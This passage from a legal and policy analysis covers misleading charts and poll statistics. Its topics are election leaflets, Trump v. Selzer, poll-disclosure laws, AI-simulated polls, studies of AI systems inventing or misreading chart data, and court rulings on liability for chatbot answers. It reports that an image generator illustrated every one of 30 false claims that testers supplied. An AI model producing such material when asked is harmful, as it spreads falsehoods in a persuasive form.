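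The two bars at 40% and 44% would go against that advice because their axis starts at 38%. A voter who objected could do little. The statement refers people to Electoral Commission guidance, which tells them to complain to the party or candidate who published the material.

### Leaflet charts at the 2026 local elections

For *Revealed* (2026), the charity Full Fact examined 331 leaflets that members of the public had uploaded to an online archive in the first two weeks of April. More than 50 contained a chart or similar graphic, and Full Fact judged at least 14 of those unreliable or misleading. The 14 came from all the major parties. Full Fact didn't try to measure how common the problem is, and acknowledged that its judgments were partly subjective.

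Most of the faults were in the data that parties chose. At least four leaflets used national polling to describe a local contest, and three used other figures, such as Westminster results, that couldn't support the local claim. Two leaflets gave no source. Two from the same ward cited an old election and left out a more recent by-election.

Labour's chart for Ealing Common, a ward in west London, combined several of these faults. Its bars for most parties showed 2024 London Assembly election results from a much larger area. Reform UK had won only 8% there, so Labour gave it a bar in the high 20s from a recent national poll. The implied total exceeded 100%. The local party told Full Fact that the diagram illustrated what could happen and that nobody should take it literally.

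Reform UK's chart in Chelmsford was the least accurately drawn. It gave Reform 34% and Labour and the Conservatives 16% each, but drew the two rivals' bars as if they stood at about 9%. Reform's bar was therefore 3.8 times as tall as each rival's, though its printed share was 2.1 times as large.

A Liberal Democrat agent in Suffolk defended a chart with badly proportioned bars as "illustrative and not a true graph as such". We Buy Any Car had tried much the same defence without success.

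After the vote, Full Fact's *Local election bar charts revisited* compared six of the charts with the results.

| Leaflet | What the leaflet suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, Ealing Common | Labour led, and votes for the Greens or Liberal Democrats were wasted | The Liberal Democrats won all three seats, the Greens came second and Reform came last |
| Greens, Gateshead | Only the Greens could stop Reform | Reform won the council with 38 seats; the Greens came fourth in votes and won three seats |
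| Conservatives, Haslemere | Reform couldn't win | The Liberal Democrats won both seats, ahead of the Conservatives |
| Reform, Chelmsford | Reform was far ahead of Labour and the Conservatives | Reform won the most votes and seats; the Liberal Democrats, whom the chart left out, came second |
| Liberal Democrats, Eastgate and Moreton Hall | The race was between the Liberal Democrats and Reform, though the bars put the Liberal Democrats third | Reform won and the Liberal Democrats came second |
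| Greens, Cowley | A doorstep survey showed that the Greens could win | The Greens won with 46%, well above their share in the survey |

The election result is a poor test of whether a chart was misleading. The Chelmsford chart was badly drawn but showed the right winner, while the Cowley chart was in proportion and clearly sourced but got most candidates' shares wrong. A law that punished parties for wrong predictions would have applied to the Cowley chart but not the Chelmsford one. A useful rule would have to be based on what the party knew when it printed the leaflet and how it drew the bars.

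In July 2025 the British government promised a code of conduct to discourage campaigners from intentionally misleading the public. It left the code out of the Representation of the People Bill it introduced in February 2026. The charity Full Fact asked MPs to amend the bill to give the code legal force, with minimum standards of honesty and accuracy, and to set up an independent committee to rule on breaches during campaigns. It also wanted the section 106 offence to cover AI-generated material explicitly.

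Parliament rejected amendments on disinformation when it passed the previous elections law in 2022. Of Full Fact's two proposals, only the code would affect a badly drawn bar chart of party support. The other would add AI-generated material to section 106, but the offence would still cover only false statements about a candidate's character or conduct. In 2025 the Speaker's Conference, a parliamentary inquiry on candidates' security, suggested that the government consider extending the offence beyond character and conduct, which would be a bigger change.

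### False political speech in the United States

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. Congress had made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four justices reasoned that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false, and two others reached the same result on narrower grounds. Governments can still punish lies that do specific kinds of harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation.

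A Minnesota law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly circulate false campaign material about a ballot question. Groups that campaigned against school funding proposals challenged the law. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2011 that even knowingly false campaign speech is not automatically excluded from First Amendment protection. It struck down the law in 2014. The judges thought opponents could answer false claims themselves and worried that campaigners would file complaints as a tactic. Another federal appeals court struck down a similar Ohio law in 2016.

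States still have limited power to ban misleading campaign charts. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore ban a chart that deliberately gives the wrong polling hours, but not one that exaggerates a candidate's lead. Federal law also forbids broadcasters from censoring candidates' own advertisements, so a television station can't require a candidate to redraw a chart.

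### Trump v. Selzer

Because the law protects campaign speech so strongly, someone suing over political numbers has a reason to present them as a defective product. Donald Trump tried this after the 2024 election.

Ann Selzer had run the *Des Moines Register*'s Iowa Poll since 1987. Her final poll before the 2024 presidential election put Kamala Harris at 47% and Donald Trump at 44%. Trump won the state by 13 points, with 56% of the vote, so the poll missed the margin by 16 points. In December 2024 he sued Selzer, her company, the newspaper and its owner, Gannett, under the Iowa Consumer Fraud Act, which is meant to protect people who buy goods and services.

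Gannett moved the case to federal court the next day. After a dispute about which court should hear it, Trump dropped the federal case and filed a new one in state court on 30 June 2025. Two other Republican politicians joined him, and the new petition added claims of fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation. Belin (2026) notes in *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level* that an Iowa law designed to quickly end weak lawsuits over public debate took effect the day after he refiled. The plaintiffs said the poll had damaged their reputations and cost them campaign time and money. They also asked for an order against publishing more deceptive polls.

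Judge Scott Beattie dismissed the case on 23 September 2026. For the purposes of his decision, he accepted the allegation that Selzer had skewed the poll and fabricated its results, although, as Belin notes, the plaintiffs never offered evidence for it. The Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2026) gives two grounds, each sufficient for dismissal.

The judge first classed the poll and the reporting on it as political speech, which has the strongest First Amendment protection. The plaintiffs had argued that the poll was commercial speech because the *Register* makes money from its journalism. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Trump v. Selzer et al (Iowa District Court for Polk County, 2026)* (2026), he replied that if a profit motive were enough, the government could regulate every part of a newspaper, including its editorials.

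The plaintiffs therefore had to fit their claim into one of the few exceptions to that protection, and they relied on fraud. The judge read the exception narrowly, as covering a false claim made to obtain money or something else of value. According to extracts published by Reason, he found two elements missing. He did not regard a poll, as an estimate of a future event, as provably false. And none of the plaintiffs had bought the poll, subscribed to the paper because of it or had any dealings with Selzer.

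Trump's lawyers answered that their clients had spent campaign money to counter the poll, whereas Alvarez's lie had gained him nothing. The judge replied that harming a plaintiff is different from taking the plaintiff's money: "Plaintiffs allege consequences. They do not allege a transaction". He added that the plaintiffs hadn't shown *actual malice*, meaning that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He also said a ban on future polls would be an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

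The claims would have failed under Iowa law even without the First Amendment. The Consumer Fraud Act claim required a deceptive act connected with advertising, selling or leasing consumer merchandise, as well as reliance and a measurable loss of money or property. The fraud claim required a statement meant to make the plaintiffs act, and an act by them that relied on its truth. Politicians who spend money to rebut a poll do so because they think other people will believe it, so they haven't relied on its truth themselves. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because pollsters and newspapers owe candidates no duty of care over such information.

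The least convincing step is the finding that a poll can't be provably false. "We interviewed 808 people and 47% of them chose Harris" describes something that has already happened, and it would be false if the pollster had made up the interviews, as the judge assumed Selzer had. The finding is right about forecasts, but the decision rests more securely on the lack of a transaction and on Iowa law.

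Who could sue over an invented poll also depends on the transaction. In 2006 the owner of DataUSA, a Connecticut polling firm, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after her staff made up answers in surveys that clients had paid for. Someone who reads a fabricated poll in a free newsletter has paid nothing for it and has no such claim.

### The subscriber's case and the appeals

Dennis Donnelly had a stronger argument that there was a transaction, because he paid $69.99 a year to subscribe to the *Register*. In January 2025 he compared the poll to a defective oven in a suit against the same defendants on behalf of all subscribers, for fraud, consumer fraud, professional malpractice and interference with the right to vote.

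A federal judge dismissed Donnelly's claims in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) relies on the *281 Care* decisions and distinguishes defamation, which harms a particular person's reputation, from deception aimed at the public. The judge did not decide whether newspapers have complete immunity for political reporting, but she held that Donnelly at least had to show actual malice.

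He argued that the size of the miss proved it, because the chance of an honest error that large was one in 3.5 million. That is roughly right if random sampling is the only source of error. With 808 people, the standard error of a three-point lead is about 3.4 points, so a miss of 16 points is nearly five standard errors. But pollsters also have to choose how to weight the answers, counting some more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. Selzer weighted by age, sex and congressional district. The judge noted that when another group reweighted the same sample using past election polling, the result moved by nine points. The size of the miss was therefore evidence of a problem with the sample or the weighting, not evidence that anyone had lied.

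The court also found each claim defective under Iowa law, according to *VICTORY! Federal district court dismisses class-action suit against pollster J. Ann Selzer* (2025) by FIRE, the free speech group that represents Selzer.

Donnelly appealed to the Eighth Circuit, which issued both *281 Care* decisions and whose three-judge panels normally have to follow its earlier rulings. In April, AAPOR, the pollsters' professional body, filed its *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Association for Public Opinion Research* (2026). AAPOR argued that some sound polls will always land far from the true figure, and that nobody can know on publication day which ones. If pollsters could be sued over an outlier, it said, small firms would give up election polling and the remaining pollsters would have a reason to nudge unusual results towards everyone else's, which would itself mislead the public. The Reporters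 Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief on the same side, according to RCFP's *Donnelly v. Des Moines Register* (2026).

In the other case, Trump's spokesman said the president would go to the Iowa Supreme Court, according to the Free Speech Center's *Iowa judge dismisses Trump's lawsuit against Des Moines Register and pollster* (2026). Belin doubts Trump will do better there. He would have to overturn both of Judge Beattie's grounds for dismissal, and the second is a matter of state law, on which the Iowa Supreme Court has the last word. If the First Amendment ground stands, it will also help companies that want to resist policing of chatbots' answers about politics.

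### Laws that make pollsters publish facts

France and Canada require whoever publishes a poll to supply the facts a reader needs to judge it, without asking a court to decide whether the result was right.

The French law, passed in 1977 and strengthened in 2016, covers published polls connected with electoral debate. The first publication must name the polling organisation and the client, and give the number of people interviewed, the dates, the questions and the margins of error. The pollster must also file a notice on its methods with a public body, the Commission des sondages. Nobody may publish a new election poll on the day of the vote or the day before. Breaches can lead to a fine of €75,000.

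Under French law, the commission can also make a news organisation publish a correction if it breaks the disclosure rules or distorts the significance of a poll's results. The commission could arguably demand one from a newspaper that printed the two bars with an axis starting at 38%. The power is aimed at the media, so it is less clear whether it covers a party's leaflet.

The Canada Elections Act requires the first person who publishes an election survey during a campaign to state who sponsored it, who conducted it, when, what population it sampled, how many people the pollster contacted and, where applicable, the margin of error. Someone who publishes a survey that doesn't use recognised statistical methods has to say so. If that rule applied to British leaflets, the Greens in Cowley would have had to say this about their doorstep survey.

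Canada used to ban publishing new polls in the last three days of a campaign. In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), its Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because requiring pollsters to disclose their methods would restrict speech less. Canada now bans publishing new polls only on polling day, until the polls close.

In Britain most disclosure is voluntary. Members of the British Polling Council, an industry association, agree to publish their sample sizes, dates, questions and detailed results. Since 2018 the council has also asked them to include a statement of uncertainty based on the record of past polls. The statement gives about a nine in ten chance that a party's true support lies within four points of the estimate. This is more realistic than the textbook margin of error because it includes errors like those in the Iowa Poll.

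The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires each advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as political and states its sponsor, the election it concerns and whether it uses targeting. A notice must give further details, such as the amount spent. These rules don't require the advertisement to be accurate, so a party could print the two bars in a correctly labelled advertisement and still comply. According to Full Fact's briefing, some large online companies stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU and Canada when they had to put details of them in public archives.

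### A four-point lead among 1,000 people

Suppose a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people puts one party at 44% and another at 40%. The margin of error on each share is about three points. A reader who knows this may compare it with the four-point gap and conclude that the lead is real. But the 95% margin on the *lead* is much wider:

1.96 × √((0.44 + 0.40 − (0.44 − 0.40)²) / 1000) ≈ 0.057

The first party could be ahead by as much as 9.7 points or behind by as much as 1.7. The margin on the lead is 5.7 points, compared with 4.3 when the same two percentages came from separate polls, because both shares now come from the same 1,000 people. A sample that happens to include too many supporters of the first party will tend to include too few supporters of the second, and both errors widen the gap. The pollster would need about 2,000 people for a four-point lead to fall just outside the margin.

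Disclosing the usual margin of error can therefore encourage the wrong conclusion, even though the figure is correct. France and Canada could easily fix this by requiring publishers that report a lead to include the margin of error on that lead.

The chart exaggerates an uncertain lead by drawing one bar three times as tall as the other. A British party could print it on a leaflet without breaking any law, though it would be ignoring the statistics regulator's advice. An American campaign would also have constitutional protection. A publisher in Canada would have to print the sample size and margin of error but would not have to change the axis.

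### Polls without voters

Some companies now sell "polls" that simulate voters instead of interviewing them. Start-ups such as Aaru were offering these by the 2024 US election. A typical method starts with a list of imaginary people whose ages, incomes, home states and past votes match the electorate's. The firm describes each person to a language model, asks how that person would vote, and adds up the answers as if they came from a survey.

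The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys. Its predictions matched more than four in five of their reported votes. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues ran a similar test with ChatGPT. The average opinions were close to those in the real survey, but the answers varied too little, the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Newer models may do better. But past votes predict most people's next vote, so matching most individual votes doesn't show that a simulation can detect the small shifts that decide elections.

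A company could fill in most of the disclosures that France and Canada require, but the answers would mean something different.

| Required fact | In a poll of people | In a simulated poll |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How many people answered | How many times the company ran the model |
| Margin of error | How much the result could vary by chance between samples of people | How much the model's answers vary between runs |
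| Dates | When people gave their answers | When the company ran the model, whose information may be older |
| Questions | The wording that people heard | Only part of the prompt, which also describes the imaginary voter |
| Client | Who might want a certain result | The same |

The first two rows cause the most trouble. If a company simulates a million voters, the textbook margin of error falls to 0.1 points. That number is almost worthless, because the main risk is that the model is wrong about voters in general, and running it more often repeats the same mistake. Reporting "Sample: 1,000,000. Margin of error: 0.1 points" would be a half-truth, even if both figures were calculated correctly.

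Simulation also makes it cheap to choose a flattering result. Suppose the model puts two parties at 42% each on average, and a campaign runs 20 simulations with 1,000 imaginary voters each. The best of the 20 will typically show the campaign's party about five points ahead. Pollsters who interview people can hide bad results too, but they have to pay for every interview.

More useful disclosures would include the fact that nobody was interviewed, the model and its version, the full prompt, the source of the imaginary voters, the number of simulations, and how well the method had predicted earlier elections that the model had no data about. A general duty to label AI-generated content would, at most, require disclosing that nobody was interviewed.

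It isn't clear that existing polling laws cover simulated polls. The French statute defines a poll, whatever its publisher calls it, as a statistical inquiry that questions a sample of a population. A company that simulates responses could argue that it questioned nobody and therefore owes no disclosure, which would leave the less reliable product under lighter rules. The Canadian Act raises the same doubt because it refers to an opinion survey of how electors will vote. If a simulation does count as a survey, the number of people contacted is zero, and the publisher would probably have to state that the survey didn't use recognised statistical methods.

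## How do AI systems mislead with charts and statistics, and how often?

People are more likely to see AI-made statistics in an infographic from an image generator or a chatbot's explanation of a chart than in a simulated poll, which is a specialised product. Researchers tested both of these more common uses in 2025 and 2026 and found high failure rates, but the percentages are hard to compare because each team defined failure differently.

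### Charts that image generators draw

*When AI Lies with Charts* (2026) examined 100 infographics in 20 subject areas, all made with Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released in November 2025. A human expert and an AI model annotated them using the 74 types of fault that Lo and colleagues had found in human-made charts. They found at least one misleading element in 99 of the 100.

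The recurring faults were invented data, inconsistent visual coding, unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts and misleading framing. Visual design faults were about as common as in Lo and colleagues' collection, but the results differed for two other categories, the source of the data and graphics whose parts contradict each other.

A pie chart with slices labelled 45%, 35% and 30% would be an example of the second, because the labels add up to 110%. That chart would be hard to make by accident in a spreadsheet, since the software calculates each slice from the numbers. An image generator produces the slices and digits together as one picture, and nothing ensures that they match.

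The 99% figure counts every infographic with at least one fault, and some of the 74 types of fault confuse readers without misleading them. Lo and colleagues collected charts that people had reported as misleading, so the comparison shows which faults are typical of the AI system, but not how often an ordinary human designer would have failed the same check. The sample is small, although sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 95% and 100%. The larger limitations are that all the infographics came from one system and that only one human judged them. The second annotator was an AI model, and such models tend to call sound charts misleading.

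A system given no data has to find or invent its numbers, so supplying the data is a fairer test of how well it draws. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on 600 prompts based on real infographics, each of which included the full data table. It checked the results with 5,259 yes-or-no questions, such as whether every data item appeared and whether sizes matched the values.

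| System | Checks passed | Infographics with no failed check | Passed: all data present | Passed: sizes match data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% | 84% | 86% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 61% | 6% | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 55% | 12% | 38% | 48% |
| Average of all ten | 39% | 7% | 21% | 26% |

The first two columns differ because each infographic faced about nine checks. If a system passes each check 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 0.9^8.8 ≈ 40% of infographics entirely right. Nano Banana Pro did a little better because its errors were concentrated in some of the infographics. A company that advertised the tool as "90% accurate" would have a problem like Workado's, since customers publish whole infographics and about half contain an error.

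Some failed checks would not mislead anyone, because a missing icon also counts as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the marking. Its scores correlated strongly with human scores (0.90), but Tang and colleagues compared averages over batches of 25 examples, so individual marks could still be wrong.

Errors are easy to miss in a polished picture. When Tang and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro for a chart of the 15 most visited websites, it drew 16 circles. Berkeley Lab's *IT Holiday Infographic* describes a small experiment in which the laboratory's IT division gave the same system the year's statistics, and it replaced the entire security section with an ice castle and a happy elf. A reader who hadn't seen the original list couldn't know that the section was missing.

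AI systems can also draw a chart by writing code for a plotting program. *PaperBanana* (2026) compares this method with image generation on statistical plots. The image generator's plots looked better but had more invented numbers and repeated elements. With code, the bars normally follow the numbers the program receives, though the AI system may still choose the axis, the period and the numbers. A company that must draw its prospectus charts "to scale" therefore has a good reason to insist on code.

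### Charts that AI systems read

A chatbot can misread someone else's chart and pass on the false impression in words. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Perils of Chart Deception* with 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading design, such as a cut axis or an upside-down vertical axis. Ten AI models answered the same multiple-choice question about each chart on a seven-point scale, for example how large the difference between two bars was. The researchers didn't warn the models that a chart might mislead.

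Ten models gave more than 16,000 answers. Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten, stretched or squashed charts affected nine, and truncated axes affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts.

That experiment measured only whether answers changed. A follow-up, *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026), measured how much further from the truth the misleading version of a chart pushed each answer. If the right answer is 3 on the scale and a model answers 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, the misleading design has added two steps of error.

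| Model | Steps of error added by an upside-down axis | Steps added by a cut axis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 |

An average of 0.38 is equivalent to one extra step of error in 38 out of 100 charts, so a cut axis like the one on the two bars caused much less error than an upside-down one. Cut axes didn't measurably mislead Gemini 2.5 Pro here, although they had significantly changed its answers in the 2025 experiment. The result depends on which charts and questions the researchers choose, so one good test score doesn't prove that a company's chatbot reads charts safely. Most of the models made fewer errors when they wrote out the chart's data and axis settings before answering.

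Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues report a larger effect in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, where models' accuracy on questions about misleading charts fell, on average, to the level of random guessing.

A model could protect its user by pointing out that a chart is misleading. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 2,336 COVID-19 tweets containing charts to 16 models. Earlier researchers had labelled half of the charts misleading. The prompt told the models that a chart "may or may not be misleading" but not what to look for.

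GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, did best overall. It caught 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were on the misleading list. That works out to about 1,010 misleading charts caught and 780 false alarms among 1,168 sound charts, or about two false alarms for every three sound charts. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, flagged nearly every chart.

The labels are partly a matter of judgment, so some of the false alarms may be defensible. Blasilli and Angelini also tested GPT-5.4 on 130 charts from a gallery of notorious misleading examples, and it flagged more than 90% of them. They took this as evidence of real detection, but the gallery contains no sound charts, so a model that flags most charts would do well even if it couldn't tell misleading charts from sound ones.

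They also asked the models how each chart misled and why its author might have designed it that way, and compared the answers with those of 11 visualization experts. The experts usually attributed faults like a cut axis to how the chart was drawn, and faults like cherry-picking to the choice of data and the wording. Most models blamed the choice of data almost regardless of the fault. No model matched the experts' overall pattern of likely motives, which included deliberate manipulation and lack of skill. A chatbot's opinion that a designer meant to deceive would be very weak evidence under a law that requires scienter.

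AI models may be less critical of misleading charts when they aren't prompted to look for flaws. In an initial study, *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda had an AI agent rate deliberately flawed charts for beauty and readability. The ratings often stayed fairly high even when the axes or proportions were wrong.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that simple faults, such as an upside-down axis, are the easiest to fix. A newer model may not do much better with a cherry-picked period, because the missing years aren't in the image and it would have to look up the full data.

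### What misleading AI charts do to readers

None of these tests measures whether AI-made charts mislead people. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) had AI models make deliberately misleading charts from correct data and tested them on 48 people in two groups. Both groups first answered questions about sound charts and did about equally well. Then one group saw misleading charts and got 71.9% of answers right, compared with 88.3% for the group that still saw sound ones.

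Wrong answers therefore rose from 11.7% to 28.1%, about 2.4 times as many. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also report 73% lower odds of a correct answer, which sounds much worse than a 16-point drop in accuracy. Relative risks in drug advertising have a similar effect.

The experiment measures the harm such charts can do, not how often AI systems make them without being asked. As in Long and Kay's study, the participants were trying to answer correctly, so people who only glance at a chart might do worse.

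### Statistics without a chart

Many AI answers give figures in sentences rather than charts. A chatbot can write "the drug halves the risk" without the base rate, or "satisfaction rose to 44%" without the sample size, and even a careful reader has no bar or axis to check for signs of a problem.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, examined 700 claims and articles that used data, with and without charts. They sorted the faults by whether they arose in the data, the analysis, the chart, the text, the reasoning or the reader's interpretation. They warn that AI writing tools may introduce errors, leave out important context or overstate certainty, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Their examples came from fact-checking sites, research collections of disputed posts, and websites known for contested claims, so they can't show how often ordinary writing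 has these faults either.

A system may also repeat a falsehood because a user supplies it. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked the image generator Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, health and brands, and it produced an image for every one. The images were pictures rather than charts, and the testers deliberately requested them, so the test provides little evidence about accidental errors. It does suggest that someone who supplies false statistics can expect a professional-looking graphic of them.

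### Four kinds of failure

For legal purposes, the failures fall into four kinds. The table uses the example of the company whose profit margin fell from 47% to 40% and then rose to 44%.

| Kind | Example | What a reader needs to expose it | Closest legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | The system doesn't know this year's margin and prints 46% | The company's accounts | False statement; claim without substantiation |
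| Distorted design | The figures are right, but the axis starts at 38% or a bar has the wrong length | The chart itself | Misleading net impression |
| One-sided selection | The chart starts in the year of the 40% margin | The earlier year's figure | Half-truth |
| Misleading source repeated as fact | A chatbot reads the company's chart and reports that the margin has tripled | The source, read carefully | Depends on what the chatbot wrote |

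Invented data is legally the simplest way for a chart to mislead, because it makes the chart false. It also falls into one of the two categories that distinguish the 100 infographics from human-made charts. An advertiser who publishes an invented figure has a second problem, because it can't have evidence for that figure.

The evidence on distorted design is the most plentiful. The usual distortion is a cut axis, but an image generator can also draw a bar that matches no scale, like those in the UKIP leaflet and OpenAI's GPT-5 chart. Where a law covers false statements but not merely misleading ones, a lawyer could use Hawley's argument to treat such a bar as a false statement.

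Researchers have measured one-sided selection least directly. Tang and colleagues supplied the data and Mahbub and colleagues supplied the charts, so neither team could observe which years or rivals a system would have picked on its own. The low scores for including all the data show that systems drop items, but random omissions don't consistently favour one side. An omission is a half-truth if the missing item would have changed the reader's view, as the 47% would. The user may also have made the selection. If a manager asks for "a chart of our margin since it hit 40%", a system that follows the request correctly will produce a one-sided chart.

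A chatbot can turn a misleading chart into a false sentence when it repeats what the chart seems to show. The company's correctly labelled bars may be misleading without being false, but a chatbot that writes "the margin has tripled" is wrong, because the margin rose by a tenth. If it writes "the company's chart shows the margin rising from 40% to 44%", the sentence is true, but the reader still doesn't learn about the 47%.

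## Whose statement is a figure that an AI produced?

A claimant who sues over a chatbot's statement that a company's margin has tripled needs a person or company to hold responsible, because a chatbot cannot be sued. That could be the *provider*, the company that builds an AI system and offers it to others, or the *deployer*, a business or person that uses an AI system in its own work or service. The person who asked for the figure may also be responsible if they passed it on.

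Few court cases so far concern statistics. Most involve false claims that an AI system produced about a person, firm or service, but their reasoning on attribution would apply equally to a percentage or a bar chart.

### Companies with their own chatbots

Two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. On 3 April 2025, in answer to a question about them, the chatbot on its website said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued the company under unfair competition law, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favour on 12 May 2026.

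The company argued that the statements weren't its own. It said a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website text and its answers to common questions, which contained no false claim about the two doctors. The chatbot then generated its replies from probabilities, without anyone at the company deciding what it should write. The Hamm court replied that a business can act through technical means, including automated ones. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had decided in 2021 that a business acts commercially when its software assembles contracts from customers' answers. That program used blocks of text that people had probably written in advance, whereas a language model composes its own sentences. The Hamm court saw no important legal difference, because no human decided on the individual answer in either case.

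The court also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whose mistakes the company merely had to guard against. The judges inferred the company's control mainly from how easily it had fixed the fault. After the association's warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, told it to answer neutrally when asked about specialist titles, and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, concludes that the company would have been responsible even if the chatbot had worked only from correct data.

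Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges thought that many consumers instead trust a computer's answer because machines seem less error-prone than people. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. If other courts agree, a note that AI can make mistakes will not help a deployer much.

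The court left open whether a company is also responsible for a false reply that the user provoked with a leading question. That matters for charts because a customer who types "show me how much happier your customers are" has asked for a flattering picture. In a 2025 German copyright case, a court held that the operators of a language model are normally responsible for its output. They may not be responsible if a user provokes the output, but simple prompts don't count as provocation.

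Aesthetify must stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The ruling was not final in June 2026, and Aesthetify can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution questions are new.

Sweden's Consumer Ombudsman took the mobile operator Hallon to court for making its customer service number hard to find. The Patent and Market Court rejected that complaint on 1 April 2026. Telekområdgivarna's *Hallon may hide the customer service phone number* reports that the judges allowed Hallon to leave the number off its website because existing customers had it in their contracts. But when customers asked the chatbot for the number, it replied that Hallon was a digital operator and offered no customer service by phone. The court held that answer misleading. Hallon had already changed it, and the penalty of 500,000 kronor applies only if Hallon breaks the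 court's ban in future.

According to the law firm CMS, the court treated chatbot answers as marketing even if they aren't trying to sell anything, so a figure in a routine service reply would count too. The ruling also shows a risk of installing a chatbot, because Hallon was entitled to leave its number off its website, but the chatbot gave a wrong answer when asked about it.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It found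 that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sees the Hamm ruling and one other as signs that judges will treat chatbots' statements like any other content on a company's website. If a broadband company's online assistant shows a customer the two satisfaction bars on their cut axis, then on the reasoning in all three cases, the company has made that comparison itself. The customer would still have to show that the chart was misleading, and these rulings help little with that because each chatbot had given a plainly false answer.

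### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

Attribution is harder when the provider has no connection with the business its system describes. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam". The search produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and associated it with companies that trapped people in unwanted subscriptions. The publisher had nothing to do with those companies.

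On 28 May 2026 the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), provisionally barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely ran a search engine and was responsible for other people's content only after someone reported an obvious violation. German law does give search engines that privilege. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a post by the auditor Vetrugno on an Oxford law faculty blog, explains that courts had long treated them as *indirect interferers*, who contribute to someone else's violation, rather than *direct interferers*, who commit it. The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer.

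The judges relied partly on the form of Google's AI overview. It answered the search query in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, and ended with advice for readers. None of the linked pages had that structure. The judges gave more weight to the fact that the overview made claims found on none of those pages. The source it listed first, a law firm's article about another company, didn't mention the publishers. Because Google had introduced the AI system and alone could influence its algorithms, the court treated the output as Google's own.

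The search engine privilege comes from a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, which reasoned mainly that people couldn't use the internet sensibly without search engines and that an operator can't investigate the claims on millions of strangers' pages. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to Google's AI overviews. Ordinary links already make the internet usable without them, and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting their authors. A 2013 decision on autocomplete suggestions didn't help Google either, because an overview gives an answer, while a suggestion only proposes a query. For similar reasons, Google couldn't rely on the EU exemption for companies that merely store other people's content.

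The court also considered how the privilege would affect victims. They couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a victim whose case needed careful checking would have nobody to sue.

Like Aesthetify, Google argued that readers know they have to check AI answers and can follow the links. The judges compared such readers to people who glance at a newspaper's front page. German press law protects the subject of a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The law firm TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* suggests that Google could put a prominent warning at the top. The current warning is a line of small grey text at the end.

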